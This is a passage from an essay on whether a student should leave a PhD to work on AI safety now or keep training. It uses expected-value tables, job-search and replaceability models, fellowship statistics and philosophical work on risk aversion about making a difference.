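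Lawsen gave arguments in both directions in the comments on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*. Leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, which favours starting, since a student can leave if timelines suddenly shorten. But if they shorten because AGI has arrived, it is too late to switch, whereas people can still act on strong evidence that timelines are longer. That favours acting as if timelines are short. Lawsen was unsure which consideration was stronger.

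The student risks more by studying than by sprinting. If she sprints and timelines turn out to be medium, she loses two years out of 11, but if she studies and they turn out to be short, she may lose her whole chance to have an impact. This may not hold for someone whose later opportunities depended on finishing by a certain age, or who would lose an irreplaceable supervisor by leaving for two years.

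The plan's payoff also depends on whether she would return to her degree. If she has only a 50% chance of returning, the payoff under medium timelines drops to about 21, and the break-even probability rises to 85%. She might get used to a salary or prefer working. Neither Levin nor Alice Blair, the student who left MIT, seems likely to go back. They may have good reasons, but a student who counts the full value of her unfinished degree should ask how likely she is to finish it.

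A leave of absence makes returning easier, because she doesn't have to apply again. Before leaving, she should find out how long the university will hold her place, whether she would keep her funding, and what she would have to do to extend the leave. Someone with an offer from a doctoral programme could ask to defer it for the same reason. If she can't defer and has no job offer, she might begin the doctorate and keep applying for jobs, since quitting after six months would do her much less harm than missing the programme and finding no work.

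The 2029 return date comes from a table with only two cases. In reality, she would know by then that AI hadn't transformed the world yet, but it might still be about to. She would have to repeat the calculation with a new forecast. After two uneventful years, she might expect to have more time left than she had thought, but rapid AI progress could make going back to university even less sensible than before.

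### Learning by trying

A person who waits idly learns only what everybody else learns from the news, while one who tries the work can also find out whether she is good at it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice for a firm, which can deploy an AI system fully, run a small pilot, or wait. Deploying earns money immediately but ties the firm to a system that may soon be out of date. A pilot earns nothing by itself, but it builds skills the firm will need if it deploys later, and the firm can still decide not to deploy.

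The pilot is better than waiting when the expected value of those skills exceeds its cost. In one of the model's examples, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. Deployment becomes the best choice, at 0.358, if the installed system can use 80% of later progress in AI instead of 20%. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, presents these invented numbers as illustrations.

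A student can commit to a career earlier if her training will stay useful as AI changes. For example, a summer spent learning how a regulator gathers evidence and drafts a rule would probably be worth more after the next few models come out than a summer spent learning one company's current tools.

In the model, the firm always reaches the second date, when it can use what it learned from the pilot. If there were a 50% chance that this date never came, the pilot in the example would be worth roughly nothing, because the firm would pay the full cost and get the benefit only half the time. The student also might never get to use what she learns from her trials, so the shorter her timelines, the more those trials need to achieve something in themselves. Unlike taking an introductory course, helping a safety team test a model can have some impact even if she never works in the field again.

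Competition also matters less to the student than to a firm. In an extension of the model, rivals make waiting less valuable because they may take the customers first. If an equally good applicant takes the job the student was considering, she misses an opportunity but the world loses very little.

In Tewari's main model, the firm knows in advance how much it will learn. A real pilot may also reveal that the whole idea is bad, which would be much of its value to a student who doesn't know whether she can do research. *Experimentation and job choice*, by Antonovics and Golan, examined jobs that differ in how quickly they reveal a worker's skills. It found patterns of job choice and wage growth in survey data on Americans that were consistent with a trade-off between information and wages.

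The less time a student has left, the less she can gain from exploring. Suppose she would achieve 1 unit of impact a year in a safe job. In a riskier job, the one person in five whom it suits achieves 3 units a year and everyone else achieves nothing, and it takes a year to find out whether the job suits her. If she tries the risky job first and falls back on the safe one, she expects 0.6 units in the first year and 1.4 in each year after that. Over ten years, she expects 13.2 units, compared with 10 from the safe job. Over two years the plans are equal, and with only one year left she should take the safe job.

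She can shorten the trial instead of giving it up. If three months were enough to find out whether the risky job suited her, she should try it whenever she had more than six months left. A one-week project with a researcher may teach her less than a year in a job would, but it takes so little time that she could do several. A young person with decades ahead has time for longer trials, at least where employers will let a beginner try the work.

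Talking to people is often the quickest step. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* typically advises people who already have some experience to spend 20 to 200 hours (at most five weeks of full-time work) reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then apply for jobs. If they can't get a job immediately, it advises them to work out the minimum additional skills, connections and credentials they need. Someone starting out may be able to get an entry-level job or a fellowship immediately and learn there.

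These conversations can correct the student's estimates of the payoffs, though they won't reveal when AI will arrive. Suppose she is 85% confident of short timelines and thinks her training is equally likely to be worth 50 units or 10 under medium timelines. Without knowing which, her best option is to sprint, for an expected 4.55 units. If mid-career people could tell her the true figure, she would invest if it were 50 and sprint if it were 10, for an expected 6.0 units. It would be worth giving up about 24% of her impact to get that information, and she could get much of it within a month.

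New information is of little use to the student if she can't afford to act on it. *The Three Axes of Success* (Chen, 2026) counts two things as part of career capital: financial runway, measured roughly in years of expenses saved, and the number of career changes a person could make without losing what they have built up. Six months of savings could let the student accept a short fellowship in another city, or leave a bad job before finding a new one. Earning that money takes time, so someone with very short timelines may do better to apply for a grant.

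How much she learns also depends on who supervises her. Chen compares two computer science students with equally well-paid internships. One repeats simple tasks with little feedback, while the other works on system design with a senior mentor who continually reviews the code. The second student gains much more career capital. The example is stylised, but it suggests asking who will review the work, and how often, before accepting a trial.

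### Choosing the signals in advance

A student who stays enrolled while watching for signs of short timelines needs to decide what would make her leave. If she waits until she feels certain, she will probably wait too long. Suppose she can act on either of two signals. The late one never gives a false alarm, but if she waits for it, she can achieve only 0.5 units by sprinting. The early one appears in 80% of cases where timelines are short, leaving her time to achieve 4 units, but also in 20% of cases where timelines are medium.

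If she can return to university after two years, the early signal is better. At even odds, her expected impact is 25.7 if she acts on the early signal, 25.25 if she acts on the late one, and 25 if she ignores both. If leaving is permanent, a false alarm reduces her impact by 48 units instead of 9, and acting on the early signal lowers her expected impact to 21.8. Acting on weak evidence is therefore worthwhile only if she can reverse the decision, which is another reason to arrange a leave of absence before she needs one.

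She can use her break-even probability to decide how strong the evidence should be. To go from even odds to the original table's 9.6 to 1, she would need evidence 9.6 times as likely to appear under short timelines as under medium ones. If her training is worth 10 units instead of 50, evidence 1.6 times as likely would be enough. A new benchmark record might meet the lower standard but is unlikely to meet the higher one, since companies would probably keep setting records under medium timelines too.

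Tewari recommends that firms state which observable results would turn a pilot into a full deployment and which would end it. Otherwise the pilot can become a permanent expense. A student who enjoys her course, or a junior researcher who likes the team, could similarly stay on without ever deciding to. She might write down that she will take leave if two forecasters she trusts both put the chance of short timelines above her threshold, and give up on research if three supervisors advise her to. She should write this before she knows the results, when she has less reason to explain them away.

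Setting review dates keeps her from reopening the question after every announcement. The AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter, so she could check them then and get on with her work in between. Ord advises people who take longer timelines seriously to spend less time on daily AI news. Annual reviews would be too infrequent if the November 2026 forecasts are right, because the most important decisions might come before the next review.

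People in policy may need to review their plans every few months even if their forecasts haven't changed, because opportunities change. A proposal that officials ignored in spring may interest them in autumn, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that another would fail. These opportunities are hard to predict. When COVID spread in March 2020, some people were useful because they had spent years planning for a pandemic, and others because they happened to be well placed and reacted quickly. A student who wants to be ready for a similar opportunity could keep in touch with a few people in government while she studies, and avoid commitments that would take her months to leave.

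### Combining the two paths

She may also be able to do some of both, for example by working part-time for a safety organisation while she studies. Suppose this mixed path achieves 3 units under short timelines and 35 under medium ones. Her expected impact is then:

| Chance of short timelines | Sprint path | Investment path | Mixed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 25 | 19 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 10 | 9.4 |
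| 90% | 4.7 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 95% | 4.85 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The mixed path beats investing when the odds of short timelines are above 5 to 1 (15/3), and it beats sprinting when they are below 16.5 to 1 (33/2). It is therefore the best choice only when the probability of short timelines is between about 83% and 94%. Someone at even odds who chose the mixed path as a hedge would give up 6 units in expectation compared with investing.

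If the investment path is worth only 10 units and the mixed path keeps the same 70% of it, the range becomes 50% to about 71%. Many well-informed people would put their own probability in that range, so anyone who doubts that her training would be worth 50 units has more reason to consider the mixed path.

The mixed path also has to be better than the average of the other two, 2.5 and 26, because an exact average would never beat them both. The figures of 3 and 35 depend on her job and her studies helping each other, as they might if she wrote her thesis on a problem her employer needed to solve. A part-time job in a bookshop would help pay for her degree, but it wouldn't raise the 0 under short timelines.

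## When the fast path also leads nowhere

Both a part-time job in AI safety and the sprint path help the student only if somebody offers her a position. The sprint path's payoffs of 5 units under short timelines and 2 under medium ones could be averages over a few people who find useful positions and many who don't. Suppose she has a 20% chance of finding one, and would then achieve 25 units if timelines are short or 10 if they are medium. The expected payoffs are still 5 and 2, so the break-even probability remains 91%. But she now has an 80% chance of achieving nothing by sprinting, whichever timeline proves correct, compared with a 50% chance by investing if the two timelines are equally likely.

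A student who sprints because she fears having no impact may therefore have picked the path more likely to leave her with none. Sprinting is the safer path only if she thinks short timelines are more than 80% likely. Maximin no longer favours sprinting, since the worst outcome on both paths is now 0.

Investing can fail even when AI leaves her enough time. Suppose she has a 40% chance of getting a useful position after her doctorate. If her figure of 50 already allowed for that risk, a successful career must be worth 125 units. If it didn't, the figure should be 20, and the break-even probability falls to 78%. Either way, if there is a 50% chance that AI leaves her enough time, she has an 80% chance of achieving nothing, the same as if she sprinted.

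| Path, at even odds | Impact if it succeeds | Chance of achieving nothing | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint, position certain | 5 or 2 | 0% | 3.5 |
| Sprint, 20% chance of a position | 25 or 10 | 80% | 3.5 |
| Investment, position certain | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Investment, 40% chance, risk already in the 50 | 125 | 80% | 25 |
| Investment, 40% chance, risk left out of the 50 | 50 | 80% | 10 |

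She would find out much sooner that a sprint had failed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nobody has hired her after six months, in which case she goes back to university. She then loses only half a year of later work, so the plan is worth about 40 units under medium timelines and 5 under short ones, and the break-even probability falls from 91% to 66%. Someone who discovers at 27 that her doctorate qualifies her for nothing useful can't recover as easily.

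### The price of a job search

People with established careers have more to lose by trying. Dan MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (2025) models someone who leaves a job, lives on savings while applying to AI safety organisations, and returns to the old job if the money runs out first. In the model, each application has the same chance of success, whatever happened to the others.

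Let *n* be the number of applications she can make in a year and *p* the chance that each one succeeds. A year of searching then brings *n* × *p* offers on average. Let *G* be how much better off she would be each year in the new job, counting salary, donations and impact in dollars, and let *H* be the number of years she expects that gain to last. If a year of searching costs her *c*, the value of the attempt is

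V = (n × p × G × H − c) × L

where *L* is the average length of the search in years, with later months counting slightly less. *L* is always positive, so only the bracket decides whether the attempt is worthwhile. She breaks even when

p = c / (n × G × H)

This formula doesn't include how long her savings last. More savings let her gamble for longer, which helps if the odds are good and hurts if they are bad.

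MacKinlay applies the model to Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-30s who gives $18,000 a year to charity and has saved enough for six months without work. A failed attempt costs her $25,000, or $50,000 for each year of searching. The new job would also cost her $78,000 a year in lower pay and lost donations. Suppose she values its impact at $100,000 a year, so that *G* is $22,000. If she finds 24 suitable openings a year and expects the gain to last three years, the break-even chance is

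50,000 / (24 × 22,000 × 3) = 3.2% per application

With those odds, 12 applications in six months give Alice about a 32% chance of an offer. A move that fails about two times out of three can therefore be a reasonable bet, and its failure wouldn't show that she got bad advice.

Short AI timelines make her want to hurry, but they also leave less time for a new job to make up for the search, so she needs better odds of finding one. If she expects the job to matter for only one year, each application needs a 9.5% chance of success, which means about a 68% chance of finding a job before her savings run out.

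The value she places on the job matters even more. If its impact is worth $80,000 instead of $100,000, *G* shrinks to $2,000 and the break-even chance rises from 3.2% to 35%. Below $78,000, the move is a loss even if she is certain to get an offer. Hardly anyone can estimate the value of a safety researcher's work to within 20%, so Alice can get almost any answer from this formula, depending on the value she assumes.

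Much of Alice's cost is private, and someone who cares only about impact would leave it out. While she searches, the world loses the $18,000 a year she would have donated. In the new job she would add $100,000 of impact but stop giving $18,000, for a net gain of $82,000. The break-even chance is then only 0.3%. But MacKinlay points out that Alice could also have donated the $25,000. If she would have, the break-even chance is about 0.8%.

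Applications are also less independent than in the model, because an applicant who doesn't suit one safety organisation probably won't suit the next. Suppose one engineer in ten has a 32% chance with each application and the other nine have no chance. The average chance per application is still 3.2%, but the chance of at least one offer from 12 applications falls from 32% to about 10%. After six rejections, the probability that Alice is one of the engineers with a chance drops from 10% to about 1%, and she should probably stop applying.

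She can get most of those rejections while she still has a salary. MacKinlay recommends applying for a few roles before resigning, and also for a grant meant for people changing careers. If a major funder turns her down, she has a reason to doubt the plan without first spending six months out of work. The student has no senior salary to give up, so she has less to lose than Alice.

### Who would have got the job otherwise

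So far Alice has counted everything she would do in the new job as her impact, including what the runner-up would have done in her place. If the student's 25 units under short timelines are her whole output in a position where the runner-up would have achieved 20, her impact there is 5 units, and a 20% chance of it is worth 1 unit instead of 5. The same correction applies to the investment path's 50 units.

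How much the person hired outperforms the runner-up depends on how talent varies among applicants. MacKinlay imagines a fixed number of jobs each year and employers who always pick the best applicants. Applicants don't know beforehand how good they are compared with the others.

In the thin-tailed version, talent follows an exponential distribution, so very good applicants exist but outstanding ones are rare. The people who clear the hiring bar do so by the same margin on average, however high the bar is. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and the average applicant would achieve 1 unit a year. The people hired achieve about 3.3 units each, but beat the best rejected applicant by only 1 unit on average. If 1,000 people apply, those hired achieve about 5.6 units each and still beat the best rejected applicant by 1 on average. A successful applicant from this larger pool who treated her own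 output as her impact would overestimate her impact more than fivefold.

An extra applicant then adds very little to a crowded field. Her chance of adding 1 unit is 10% with 100 applicants and 1% with 1,000. Alice would give up $78,000 a year, so the move is a loss for her at any pool size unless the average applicant's work is worth more than that.

In the heavy-tailed version, a few people would achieve vastly more than the rest. MacKinlay uses a Fréchet distribution, in which the share of people above a high level *x* falls roughly as x^(−α), and a smaller α means more extreme talent at the top. Someone who wins a job against a huge field is then probably exceptional, and may be far better than the person she displaced. Her average contribution grows in proportion to K^(1/α), where *K* is the number of applicants. If the pool grows a hundredfold while the number of jobs stays the same:

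| Talent distribution | Chance of getting a job | Contribution if hired | Expected contribution of each applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1/100 as high | unchanged | 1/100 as high |
| Fréchet, α = 3 | 1/100 as high | 4.6 times as large | about 1/22 as high |
| Fréchet, α = 2 | 1/100 as high | 10 times as large | 1/10 as high |

Heavy tails make it more reasonable to enter a crowded competition, but an applicant's expected contribution still falls as the pool grows, and more of it comes from the small chance that she is exceptional. In the model, employers also judge applicants perfectly. If real employers can't identify the best of a thousand applicants, much of the benefit of a large pool disappears.

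MacKinlay also argues that heavy tails can attract far too many applicants. In a revised version of the heavy-tailed example, the field would do best with about 11,600 applicants, but more than 178,000 would find it worth trying. This is because one more application costs Alice only about $690 on the model's scale, while a failed attempt deprives the field of donations at a rate of $18,000 a year.

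That comparison is misleading because it sets the cost of one application against the cost of a whole search. A failed six-month search costs Alice $25,000 and the field $9,000 in donations, so she has more reason to hold back than the field has to discourage her, at least if she accounts for the person she would displace. Too many people may still apply, but the more likely reason is that they count all the work they would do in the job as their own impact.

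Some kinds of work avoid the competition for jobs. MacKinlay suggests that Alice could persuade her present employer to take AI safety more seriously, or start an organisation that creates new jobs. The student could help a small team with something it had no money to hire anyone for, which would displace nobody, though she would still need somebody to supervise her.

### How often people get in

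The MATS fellowship is one of the quickest ways for beginners to get into AI safety research. It pays and houses them for 10 to 12 weeks and pairs them with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In an earlier announcement, it put the figure at 80% for people who finished before 2025, and said that 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. By then, more than 450 researchers had been through the programme.

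These are good results, but they leave out everyone MATS turned away. The fellowship is growing but still small. Its summer cohort grew from 98 fellows and 57 mentors in 2025 (MATS, *Summer 2025*) to 120 fellows and 100 mentors in 2026 (MATS, *Summer 2026*). MATS also added an autumn cohort in 2026, bringing the total to three cohorts a year.

Suppose MATS accepts 5% of applicants and 75% of those accepted stay in the field. Then about 4% of applicants succeed by this route. The student's full chance is higher, because applicants MATS rejects can apply elsewhere or try again. But if 4% were her whole chance, the sprint path's payoffs would fall from 5 and 2 to 1 and 0.4, and the break-even probability would rise from 91% to 98%. She can assume a better chance than the average applicant's only if she has some reason to think she is stronger than most, for example because a researcher who has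 seen her work wants more of it.

The 75% is also weak evidence of what the fellowship caused. MATS chooses people who already look likely to do well, and some of them would have found jobs in AI safety without it. In a cohort of 120, 75% is 90 people. If 60 of them would have entered the field anyway, the fellowship brought in 30. To estimate how many would have entered anyway, somebody would have to follow the applicants who only just missed a place and count how many got in by another route.

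Even this quick route takes months. Applications for the summer 2027 cohort open on 17 December 2026, and the programme runs from 1 June to 20 August. In the previous round, MATS told successful applicants between mid-March and early April. Someone who chose this route in December 2026 would therefore not start her research until June. If the forecasts from Lifland and colleagues are right, she might have only a few months after finishing in August to use what she had learned.

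Experienced people looking for ordinary jobs are also unlikely to get them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with people who hire. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects role. If every applicant were equally likely to get the job, each would have a 0.15% chance, about a twentieth of what Alice needs to break even.

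That figure overstates the competition a good applicant faces. Recruiters told the interviewers that AI now writes many applications, and that some candidates could not discuss the experience on their CVs. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance immediately. If the best few of them are about equally good, whoever gets the job makes little difference by taking it. Applying also uses up the applicants' time. If each of the 670 spent three hours on the form, together they spent over a year of full-time work applying for one position.

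The same interviews also contain evidence for the opposite view, since some of these organisations leave posts empty for months rather than risk a bad hire. Someone who fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty displaces nobody, so she can count nearly everything she does there as her own impact. The employers may be right to be so picky if a few people are far better at the work than the rest, but they may also be missing good candidates. One organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Interviewees also complained about employers who screened for familiarity with the AI safety community, which may favour a student who has spent a year going to its events over a senior civil servant.

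Hiring can be slow enough to defeat the purpose of a sprint. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours. In a process that long, Alice's savings would run out two months before the decision. Before applying, someone who thinks she has only a year should ask how long the process takes, and she should favour employers who can decide in weeks.

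The 25 interviews are a small sample. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented. The 670 applications all come from one employer. MacKinlay wants employers to publish how many people apply, reach an interview and receive an offer for each kind of role and level of seniority. The student could then look up the odds for people like her instead of guessing 20%.

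### Experts within a year

Supporters of a quick move into AI policy have seen many smart people who weren't geniuses go from knowing very little to being top experts on a niche, and contributing significantly to policy, within 12 months. Many policy problems are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and some are narrow enough that a determined newcomer can read almost everything about them in a few months.

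The explanation is plausible, and it answers part of the worry about replaceability. If only three people understand how governments could verify limits on the use of AI chips, a fourth may add a lot, and she can start reading without first competing against 670 others. The student has no such advantage in a field where experts have been publishing for 30 years.

But she can't work out her own chances from a list of people who succeeded. Twenty experts who rose within a year could have come from 40 people who tried, a 50% success rate, or from 2,000, a 1% rate. Someone who meets only the 20 can't tell which. If 2,000 tried, the other 1,980 went back to their old jobs, and a person working in AI policy has little reason to hear of them.

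Studying only the successes can also teach her the wrong methods. Suppose 80% of the fast risers and 80% of those who failed moved to Washington, published every week and asked dozens of people for advice. Those habits made no difference to their chances, but she might think they did if she looked only at the fast risers. The fast risers may instead have had savings that let them work unpaid, a friend in the right office, or a subject that became urgent the month after they chose it.

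Accounts by people who failed are rarer, and reading only those would bias her in the opposite direction. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes an unsuccessful attempt by a software developer with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford. The developer tells readers not to base their decision on it, and to look for a good survey of people who have tried.

The student could do a small survey of her own by choosing a fellowship or introductory course from two years ago, finding everyone who took part, and asking what they are doing now. Thirty people would give her only a rough success rate, but they would include those who gave up, who could tell her how long they lasted and why they stopped.

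## Is it reasonable to fear having no impact?

Suppose the student finds that four in five of the people she surveys achieved nothing. Expected value already includes that risk. A 20% chance of 25 units of impact has an expected value of 5 units. If she lowers that figure again because the path will probably fail, she counts the same risk twice. The second deduction makes sense only if a high chance of achieving nothing is bad in itself, apart from its effect on her expected impact.

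Many people feel that it is reasonable to fear having no impact. In her original table, at even odds, investing is worth 25 units and sprinting is worth 3.5. But if she invests, she has a 50% chance of looking back on years of preparation that changed nothing. She might sprint to avoid that, while believing she was doing it for the good of the world.

### When a surer contribution is worse for the world

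*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) calls this attitude difference-making risk aversion. Someone is risk averse about a quantity if she prefers a guaranteed amount of it to a gamble with the same average, such as $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150. Here the quantity is the difference her own choice makes, compared with doing nothing. She would accept a smaller expected difference to be more certain of making one.

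She could instead be risk averse about how the world turns out, whoever is responsible. The two attitudes can recommend different choices. In a version of the paper's main example, a coin toss and one person's choice determine how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A adds 10 whether a coin lands heads or tails. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so someone who badly wants to avoid contributing nothing will choose A. But if the world would otherwise be at 10 on heads and 0 on tails, A gives it an even chance of ending at 10 or 20, while B gives it an even chance of 10 or 21. Nobody who cared only about the world would choose A, because B stochastically dominates it, meaning that B is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some. The mistake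 can be large, since someone who valued her contribution by its square root would keep choosing A until B added 40 on tails.

B looks bad for her and good for the world because it pays off when the world would otherwise do badly. The student's choice may not work this way. At even odds, investing stochastically dominates sprinting only if the world without her would be between 2 and 45 units better under short timelines than under medium ones. If she expects short timelines to be worse, sprinting adds its 5 units when the world would otherwise be worse off, and she could choose it without considering herself.

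The paper's second argument involves two people, Rio and Renzo. Each can take a safe option, which saves two lives but does a little harm (worth 0.1 lives, say), or a risky one, which saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky options will succeed. If both take the risk, they are certain to save four lives between them. If both take the safe option for fear of saving nobody, they save the equivalent of 3.8 lives. Two researchers are in a similar position if they could work on rival methods of controlling AI and only one method can succeed. If each works on a different method, one of them will have wasted years, but someone will certainly have worked on the right method.

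Well-meaning people can also fail to coordinate because they have false beliefs about each other's plans. Greaves and colleagues think Rio and Renzo's case is different, because the pair's preferences alone could lead them to do worse than they might have, even if they knew everything about each other.

Caring about one's own impact can also lead to strange hopes. In another of the paper's examples, Jon hopes that a landslide is severe, because he would then save six people while 14 died, rather than two while one died. A student who left university to sprint might hope that AI arrives early, and one who stayed might hope that the problem is still unsolved when she graduates. These hopes do little harm by themselves, since they don't change when AI arrives.

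### What can be said for the fear

Perhaps the student wants her life to have meaning and also wants the world to go well. Greaves and colleagues do not call this immoral, and they allow that morality may involve more than benevolence. But they doubt that someone who seeks meaning through helping others can coherently find it by helping them less.

That seems too strict for a decision about forty years of someone's life. She can reasonably give up some impact for a career she will be glad to have had, as she might to live near her family. But she should know how much she is giving up. At even odds, sprinting reduces her expected impact by 86% if her training would be worth 50 units, and by 30% if it would be worth 10.

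A better defence of the fear is that people who see no results get discouraged. If there is a 30% chance that fear of wasting her time would make her abandon the doctorate, the expected value of the investment path should be 35 instead of 50. This is a reason to take the fear seriously, but the lower expected value already accounts for it, so outcomes with no impact need no extra penalty.

Another defence is that she can roughly estimate what her own work would add but has little idea how good the world will be in total, so she might concentrate on the part she can estimate. But some of what she would then ignore is important and easy to find out, such as whether anybody else is preparing for the same date.

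Some people distrust expected value because it seems to let tiny chances of enormous benefits outweigh everything else. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor, Evie, whose $1,000 has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing human extinction. They cite the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that an altruist would be irrational to maximise expected value in such cases. The student can agree with Monton and still invest, because a 50% chance of being ready in time is far higher than Evie's chance of success.

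But the 50% may be the wrong probability to consider. Suppose a unit of impact is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe. Sprinting then gives her about a 3.5 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and investing about 25 in a million. On either path, she will almost certainly make no difference to whether one happens. If that is what she fears, investing gives her the better chance of avoiding it. Sprinting looks safe only if she counts finished work, such as a published paper or an amended rule, as impact in itself.

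Her fear also depends on what counts as doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept doing nothing as the baseline for the sake of argument, but it is unclear what that means for a student. If she is already enrolled, it means staying, and leaving to sprint would add 5 units under short timelines and subtract 48 under medium ones. Against that baseline, sprinting is the frightening option, even though the two paths and the world are the same as before.

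None of this is an argument against trying to make a difference. In a talk also called *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves says people should be careful about thinking in these terms. Someone who maximises the *expected* difference she makes will choose the same path as someone who maximises how good she expects the world to be.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

A person can be averse to risk without caring who gets the credit. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility, and Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, applies it to doing good. The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which a person is sure to do at least as well as. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well:

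value = x₁ + r(P(at least x₂)) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(P(at least x₃)) × (x₃ − x₂) + …

The outcomes are ordered from worst (x₁) to best, and r turns probabilities into weights. If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might square the probabilities, so that an improvement with an 80% chance counts for 64% of its size and one with a 40% chance for only 16%. As Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, an outcome's weight therefore depends on both its own probability and the chance of getting something strictly better.

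In the student's table, let *p* be the probability of short timelines. With squared probabilities the paths are worth

sprint path: 2 + 3p²

investment path: 50(1 − p)²

At even odds, sprinting scores 2.75 and investing scores 12.5, so even a rather cautious student should invest. The two scores are equal when *p* is about 73%, compared with 91% under ordinary expected value. If her training would be worth only 10 units, squaring lowers the break-even probability from 62% to 48%, so at even odds she should slightly prefer to sprint.

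| Payoffs | Break-even, ordinary probabilities | Break-even, squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 91% | 73% |
| Investment worth 10 instead of 50 | 62% | 48% |
| Sprint has a 20% chance of 25 or 10 units | 91% | 87% |
| Same sprint, and investment has a 40% chance of 125 units | 91% | 80% |

The last two rows include the risk of never getting a useful position. Squaring then penalises the sprint path too, so caution favours that path much less. Before treating her caution as a reason to leave university, a student should find out how likely she is to be hired.

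These figures weight her own contribution, so the objections from Greaves and colleagues apply to them. If she applied the weights to the state of the world instead, they would favour work in whichever case would leave the world worse off. The break-even probability would be 69% if short timelines were worse and 95% if medium ones were, assuming she knew how well the world would do without her in each case and the gap was larger than anything she could add. Risk aversion about the world can be a stronger reason to sprint than risk aversion about her own impact, or it can be a reason to invest.

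Risk aversion can also favour work that will probably change nothing. Buchak compares three programmes that each add about one unit of good on average. The first makes a small improvement that is almost certain. The second cuts the chance of a disaster worth −100 by one percentage point, and the third raises the chance of a triumph worth 100 by one point. If the disaster and the triumph each start with a 10% chance, a risk-averse weighting that squares probabilities gives the programmes values of 1, 1.81 and 0.21. The cautious choice is therefore to work on preventing the disaster, even though this work has a 99% chance of making no difference. Someone who fears having no impact would choose the small, sure improvement.

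### The main objection to the weights

Squaring probabilities lets irrelevant possibilities change a decision. Suppose the student is 75% confident of short timelines, and squared probabilities favour sprinting by 3.7 to 3.1. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that an article she has already published will be so influential that her total impact is 100 units whatever she does next. Her choice matters only if the article fails, and in that case both paths are as good as before. Yet squared probabilities now favour investing by 32 to 28.

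Expected utility theory avoids this through the sure-thing principle, which holds that cases where two options turn out the same should not affect the choice between them. Buchak rejects the principle because she thinks there is more than one rational way to weigh a chance of something better. Her theory also has a mathematical foundation much like the one Savage gave for expected utility. According to a review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she proves a theorem that connects a person's preferences to their probabilities, utilities and attitude to risk.

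Even if it is reasonable for people to be risk-averse about their own prospects, it may be less reasonable when the benefits go to others. The people a donation helps gain nothing from the donor's peace of mind. Snowden (2015) argues that risk aversion is unjustified when a person's preferences are altruistic, so a donor who gives once should choose a single charity.

The dispute may matter less than it seems to for one person's career choice. Buchak cites a result by Christian Tarsney that if the rest of the world's prospects are uncertain enough, in a technical sense, the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominates the other, so even a risk-avoidant person should choose it. One student's contribution is tiny compared with everything else that could go well or badly, so even if she is risk averse about the world, she may often choose by expected value. The calculation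 behind the 69% above leaves out that uncertainty.

The student may also dislike having no firm probability for short timelines. Buchak considers people who judge an option by weighing its lowest expected value against its highest, across the probabilities they find credible. If the student finds anything from 20% to 95% credible, investing is worth between 2.5 and 40 units, and sprinting between 2.6 and 4.85. She should then sprint only if she gives almost no weight to the highest values. Disliking unknown odds has the same problem as risk aversion when people apply it to the difference they make themselves. Greaves and colleagues show that two people who each insist on known odds can together be certain to save fewer lives than if both had accepted unknown ones.

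### Risks that a whole group shares

Rio and Renzo would do better if each cared about what they achieved together. Greaves and colleagues accept this, but wonder why the group should include only the two of them. If it grows to include everybody, concern for what the group achieves becomes ordinary concern for the world.

A group can also bear some risks that would frighten an individual. Suppose short and long timelines are equally likely, and the chance of a useful position is 20% after sprinting and 40% after investing. One person then has an 80% chance of achieving nothing on either path. If ten people sprint, the chance that they all achieve nothing is only 11%, and it is lower still in a larger group, because one person's failed job search doesn't make the others fail.

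The date of transformative AI does not average out, because everyone faces the same one. If ten people invest, the chance that they all achieve nothing is still just over 50%, and adding another ninety barely changes it. For a hundred people, using the student's average payoffs:

| | Total if short | Total if medium | Chance that nobody achieves anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sprint | 500 | 200 | almost 0% |
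| All invest | 0 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Fifty on each path | 250 | 2,600 | almost 0% |

Recruiting more investors or training them better still leaves them with no impact if timelines are short. A group that wants to achieve a lot under medium timelines and something under short ones has to put some of its members on each path.

Dividing lowers the group's expected impact. At even odds, a divided group can expect 1,425 units, compared with 2,500 if all hundred people invest. If every unit is worth the same, they should all invest and accept a 50% chance that the whole group achieves nothing. The group's fear of failure is no better a reason to give up expected impact than the student's.

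### When a group should divide

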